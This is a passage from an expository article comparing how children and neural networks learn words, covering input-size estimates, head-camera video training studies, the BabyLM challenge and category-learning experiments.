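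It is also unclear whether reversal failures set networks apart from people. Berglund and colleagues left open whether people have some version of the problem. Several of the children who heard "chromium" knew it was a colour word but still called olive by its old name, so knowing something about a word didn't guarantee that they could produce it. Still, a child who has learned to fetch the koba on request would usually be expected to do better than 0% when shown it and asked what it is.

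## How does a network's experience compare with a child's?

A child who learns "koba" at age three has already been listening to speech for three years. Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, estimates how much speech that is. In hand-transcribed recordings of 42 children from two earlier studies, adults typically said 1,537 words an hour to the child. At 12 waking hours a day, that is about 561,000 words a month. The amount varies a lot between families, and a child one standard deviation above the average hears 1.71 times as much. About two-thirds of children should fall between the outer columns of this table.

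| Age | Less talkative family | Typical | More talkative family |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.9 million | 6.7 million | 11.5 million |
| 2 | 7.9 million | 13.5 million | 23 million |
| 3 | 11.8 million | 20.2 million | 34.5 million |
| 4 | 15.7 million | 26.9 million | 46 million |

The table assumes that adults talk at the same rate whatever the child's age. In four other sets of recordings, Frank found no significant change in that rate between 8 and 36 months.

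Other estimates are similar. *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (2021) uses 13,000 words a day, or 19 million in the first four years. *How poor is the stimulus?* (2023) gives 10 to 33 million words by age three for American children. So 20 million is a reasonable middle figure for a three-year-old.

How much adults talk to children varies even more around the world than within the United States and Europe, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. Within those two regions, children who hear more language tend to have larger vocabularies. Yet children in different cultures seem to learn on about the same timetable. Children who are rarely spoken to directly may learn more from overhearing others, in which case counting only the speech addressed to them misses part of what they learn from.

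### Working out the ratio

Feng, Tan and Frank (2026), in *Baby Scale*, put the training text of modern large language models at 10¹² to 10¹³ words, or one to ten trillion. Dividing by a three-year-old's 20 million gives

10¹² / (2 × 10⁷) = 50,000

10¹³ / (2 × 10⁷) = 500,000

At 6.7 million words a year, a child would need about 150,000 years to hear a trillion words. Frank's upper limit for a three-year-old is 30 to 40 million words, and a trillion is still 25,000 times as many as 40 million. Disagreements about how much children hear therefore matter little to this comparison.

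The ratio compares how much language the two learners have heard or read in total, not how many examples of a new word they need. A pretrained model that reads "dax" for the first time already has experience with language, as does a three-year-old who first hears "chromium". Comparing the child's one hearing of "chromium" with the model's entire training would be unfair because it leaves out the child's earlier experience.

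A word count also leaves out most of what happened at snack time. The child could see the olive tray and pick it up, and the teacher had a reason for asking. A model trained only on text has none of this. Evolution may also have given the child's brain useful tendencies that a network has to learn from data. Nobody knows how many words of training text would make up for these differences.

### Later words take fewer hearings

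A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, while a preschooler may hear "ibex" a few times at the zoo and repeat it the next day. Frank describes this change with a simple model. If *t* is a child's age, the odds that the child says a particular word follow

log(odds) = *c* + κ log *t*

where *c* depends on the child and the word. If κ is 1, every hearing counts equally, so the odds double when the child has heard twice as much. If κ is larger, later hearings count for more.

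Frank fitted the model to vocabulary checklists that parents had filled in for 1,841 children learning English, Norwegian or Japanese. The average κ was between 10.6 and 13.3, depending on the dataset. If a child has a 10% chance of saying a word at 18 months, a κ of 1 would raise that chance to 13% by 24 months, whereas a κ of 11 would raise it to 72%.

Frank then trained small language models on up to 24 million words of transcribed conversation with children and measured how quickly each word became easier to predict. For the models, κ was about 1. So training a network on the kind of speech that children hear isn't enough to make its learning speed up.

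Some of the children's acceleration may come from better pronunciation, because the checklists recorded what children said and older children pronounce words better. But this is unlikely to explain a difference as large as that between 1 and 11.

### Sixty-one hours from one child's point of view

Researchers have also tried to remove the difference in experience by training networks on what a particular child saw and heard. In 2024 Wai Keen Vong and colleagues trained a network on 61 hours of video from a camera on one child's head, with roughly 38,000 transcribed utterances. The video amounts to about five days of the child's waking life. Vong and Lake (2025) explain the method and extend it to more children in *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning*.

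One part of the network turns a video frame into a list of numbers, **v**, and another turns the words spoken at that moment into a list of the same length, **u**. For *N* such pairs, the loss for matching frames to utterances is

*L* = −(1/*N*) Σᵢ log [ exp(**v**ᵢ·**u**ᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(**v**ᵢ·**u**ⱼ/τ) ]

The product **v**ᵢ·**u**ⱼ is large when frame *i* and utterance *j* have similar representations, and τ is a fixed number that sets how sharply the loss distinguishes more similar pairs from less similar ones. A second term compares each utterance with the frames in the same way. Training therefore makes each frame's representation more similar to that of the utterance heard at the time and less similar to those of other utterances. This works much like the tally of words and objects that Smith and Yu's infants may have kept.

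The test gave the network a word such as "ball" and four frames from the child's videos, and the task was to pick the frame that showed a ball. The network was right 61.6% of the time across 22 common categories, compared with 25% for guessing. CLIP, a model trained on a vast number of captioned pictures from the internet, got only 66.7% on the same test, partly because frames for words like "floor" and "hand" are ambiguous.

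The network did only modestly well with new pictures of 64 kinds of object. It also averaged the words of each utterance, so it ignored their order. The test covered some of the words the child heard most often, and the network had gone through the recordings many times, so the test didn't measure learning a word from one hearing.

Vong and Lake repeated the experiment with about 500 hours of video from three children, including the original one, and 266,000 automatically transcribed utterances. They trained separate networks for each child and tested them on 41 categories. The best network for each child scored 51%, 49% and 43%. The lowest score was for a child whose parents often talked to each other about things the camera couldn't see. With about 3.5 times as much data from the original child as in 2024, accuracy on the original test was 63.2%, a surprisingly small improvement.

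All these networks were trained on shuffled recordings many times over, whereas a child lives through each day once and in order. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers argued that such differences undermine any conclusions about children. *Continual Visual and Verbal Learning Through a Child's Egocentric Input* (2026) describes a network that learned to link words and objects in a single pass through recordings in their original order, which answers part of this objection.

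### Forty-eight children and a borrowed visual system

The largest study of this kind is *Scaling cross-situational word learning on children's naturalistic experiences* (Frank, Tan and colleagues, 2026). It used 2,441 hours of video from 48 children, which is about seven months of one child's waking life. It also separated learning to see from learning what words refer to, which earlier studies had combined. Some of its networks used a visual system trained only on the children's videos, and others used one trained on 1.7 billion pictures from the internet. At one picture per second, a child would need well over a century of waking life to see that many.

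With the internet-trained visual system, the best network matched words to photographs of 60 common objects 81.6% of the time. Networks with the child-trained system did far worse, though still better than chance. Both kinds of visual system could sort the test photographs into categories almost perfectly, so the child-trained system was probably weakest on the cluttered scenes in the training videos. The experiment therefore gives the network the same words as a child but not the same visual experience.

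An AI model rated only about 10% of the utterances as referring to something visible, though comparison with human ratings suggests the figure is about 16%. The networks learned mostly from these utterances. The best network scored 88.8% when trained on them alone, higher than when trained on all the recordings. Removing them sharply reduced accuracy, while removing an equal number of other utterances slightly improved it. Using recordings from more children helped only when it also increased the total amount of data.

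The networks also learned at a different pace from children. At age one, children have had more hours of experience than the recordings contain but recognise few of the 60 objects' names, and they then learn very fast during their second year. The networks started learning from small amounts of data and improved more gradually. On a harder vocabulary test made for children aged 5 to 12, the best network scored only 48%, partly because many of the words never came up in the recordings.

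### Competing on a child's word budget

The BabyLM challenge, which began in 2023, invites researchers to train language models on no more text than a child might encounter. The organisers set the limit at 100 million words, rounding up from the 24 to 84 million that a child would hear by age 12 at 2 to 7 million words a year (*Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*, 2025). A harder track allows only 10 million.

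*Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports results for the 32 models entered in the 2025 challenge. The models did best at grammar. The BLiMP test uses pairs such as "the dogs bark" and "the dogs barks", and a model passes if it assigns the higher probability to the grammatical sentence. Some models trained on 100 million words or fewer did about as well as a Llama model with 70 billion weights. On a test of basic world knowledge, though, they scored close to chance.

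Tests with invented words gave mixed results. In a version of Berko's wug test, models had to form past tenses of invented verbs such as "veed", and the score measured how closely their preferences matched people's. Scores stayed flat for the first 10 to 50 million words of training and then began to rise. When models had to choose between nouns like "cormasivity" and "cormasiveness", more training made no clear difference.

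Another BabyLM test, called word learning, checks whether a model learns words in the same order as children. A model could do well on it and still need thousands of examples of each word. Charpentier and colleagues considered changing some of the tests that require extra training so that they used worked examples in the prompt instead. They dropped the idea because models trained on so little text couldn't reliably learn from a prompt. They cite earlier research in which the attention heads needed for learning from a prompt appeared only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, more than 100 times what a three-year-old has heard. Ordinary training on a child's amount of text thus seems to produce good grammar long before anything like fast mapping, although Minnow's special practice brought some of that ability to networks trained on child-sized text.

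Feng and colleagues found a similar split with real family conversations. They trained models on transcripts from 20 English-speaking families, separately and together. The best model trained on all 2.8 million tokens scored 67% on a grammar test, where guessing gives 50%, but about 51% on COMPS, which tests whether a model gives an invented kind of thing the properties of its larger category. Three-year-olds would presumably do better, but 2.8 million tokens is about five months of a typical child's input. Models trained on up to 200 million tokens of conversations written by GPT-4 did better on both tests.

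The 2026 edition of BabyLM covers English, Dutch and Chinese, according to *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026). *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) reports that the best English BLiMP score in BabyLM's multilingual track was 80.75% as of September.

### The same short lesson for children and a network

Researchers can't reproduce a child's whole experience in a network, but they can give both the same short lesson. In *Feature, Alignment, and Supervision in Category Learning*, Qiu and Leong (2026) gave one to 24 children aged five to seven and to a standard image-recognition network, which they trained 20 times from different random starting points.

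Each child learned six invented categories, such as "modis", each defined by size, shape or surface pattern. For each category, the child saw six pairs of objects for six seconds each. The experimenter named the modis in one, three or all six pairs, and otherwise said "Look at these!" The child then had to pick out the six modis from 12 new objects.

Qiu and Leong also varied how easy the pairs were to compare, which they call alignment. With high alignment, a modi and a non-modi differed only in the feature that mattered, while two modis shared that feature but had different colours. With low alignment, modis and non-modis differed in other ways too, and two modis shared a colour as well as the feature that mattered, so it was harder to work out what "modi" meant.

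| Category based on | Alignment | Children, one named pair | Children, six | Network, one named pair | Network, six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | High | 69% | 100% | 91% | 90% |
| Size | Low | 56% | 48% | 100% | 100% |
| Shape | High | 100% | 96% | 53% | 80% |
| Shape | Low | 79% | 90% | 60% | 60% |
| Pattern | High | 100% | 100% | 68% | 90% |
| Pattern | Low | 81% | 82% | 72% | 93% |

Children found size hardest and did very well with shape, while the network found shape hardest and did very well with size. Low alignment reduced the children's scores by about 20 percentage points on average but had no reliable overall effect on the network. Naming more pairs made no reliable difference to the children but helped the network, except with size, where the network already did well, and with shape when alignment was low.

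Part of the difference probably comes from prior experience. The children had almost seven years of experience with objects and their names, and a noun like "modi" suggests a kind of thing with its own shape. The children might have done better with size if the new word had been an adjective, as Qiu and Leong also suggest. Qiu and Leong leave tests of networks with prior visual training to future research.

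The training wasn't quite the same, either. For pairs without names, the network's training still included whether the two objects belonged together, but the experimenter didn't tell the children. The network also trained on its pairs 200 times. The children's score was the share of the six modis they found, which doesn't penalise a child for choosing too many objects. With 18 combinations of conditions, each of the children's percentages is based on about eight children. The opposite results for shape and size are large enough to take seriously, but the smaller differences may not be.

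### What might account for the gap?

Some researchers think children need less data because they are born with constraints on what they will consider. If so, an ordinary network given a child's input should draw conclusions from it that children don't. *How poor is the stimulus?* reports such a case. English speakers turn "The boy who is smiling is happy" into a question by moving the second "is", which belongs to the main clause. Moving the first one would give "Is the boy who smiling is happy?", and children very rarely make that kind of mistake. Networks trained on 8.5 million words of speech to children preferred questions based on word order rather than sentence structure. This shows that these networks lacked something children have, but not that children are born with it. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026) provides training sets of 10 to 100 million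 words for testing several such cases in the same way.

The innate constraint might instead concern vision. *Objects Before Words* (Silva, Gebreselasie and colleagues, 2026) built a preference for whole objects into a network that learns from head-camera video. The network picks out possible objects, follows them for a short time around each utterance, and matches the words to those objects instead of the whole scene. If children start with a preference like this, adding one should reduce the data a network needs. The benefit of a good visual system in Frank and colleagues' experiment is consistent with this idea, but that system had learned from internet pictures, so the experiment can't show which parts of human vision are inherited.

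A different view is that children's input is richer than a word count suggests, because they also see and touch what people talk about. If so, networks should learn more from the same number of words when they also get pictures. So far the evidence is weak. Frank and colleagues found that word meanings learned from video captured some of people's judgements about which words are related, including some that text alone missed. But a simple text-only model trained on the same utterances matched those judgements better overall (a correlation of 0.45, against 0.31). Only one model was entered in BabyLM's 2025 track with pictures, and it scored below the organisers' own. Lin, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *EgoBabyVLM*, point out that current methods developed for captioned web pictures work poorly on video in which the words seldom match the view.

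Social cues could help with that problem. A child who follows a speaker's gaze can tell which of the many things in view the speaker means, and whether the speaker means any of them. Toddlers who are more sensitive to such cues tend to learn words faster. This suggests that a network should need much less data if the utterances about something visible are marked for it, and the 88.8% score from a small share of the recordings supports this. But another AI model selected those utterances, whereas a child has to work out which ones they are. Conversation by itself has helped less. In BabyLM's 2025 track where a larger model gave feedback, the winner scored 37.6 overall, compared with 43.5 for the best model trained on text alone.

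The remaining possibility is that children have a better way of learning. If this is right, changing how a network trains should help even when the data stay the same. In BabyLM, the most effective entries changed the training objective or the network's design. Presenting easier text first was the most popular approach but worked less well. Children's way of learning may also improve over time, since a child who knows that objects with the same name usually have similar shapes, or who understands the rest of the sentence, can learn more from each new word. That would explain the acceleration Frank found.

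As children's brains mature, better memory and faster processing could produce the same acceleration. If maturation is the main cause, the speed of word learning should depend mostly on a child's age. If children are learning how to learn, it should depend more on how much language they already know. Frank also cites a 2009 study by Mitchell and McMurray, in which a simulated learner used words it already knew to help it learn others. This affected when words were learned but didn't by itself make learning accelerate. So if learning to learn is the explanation, it must involve more than each known word making the next one a little easier.
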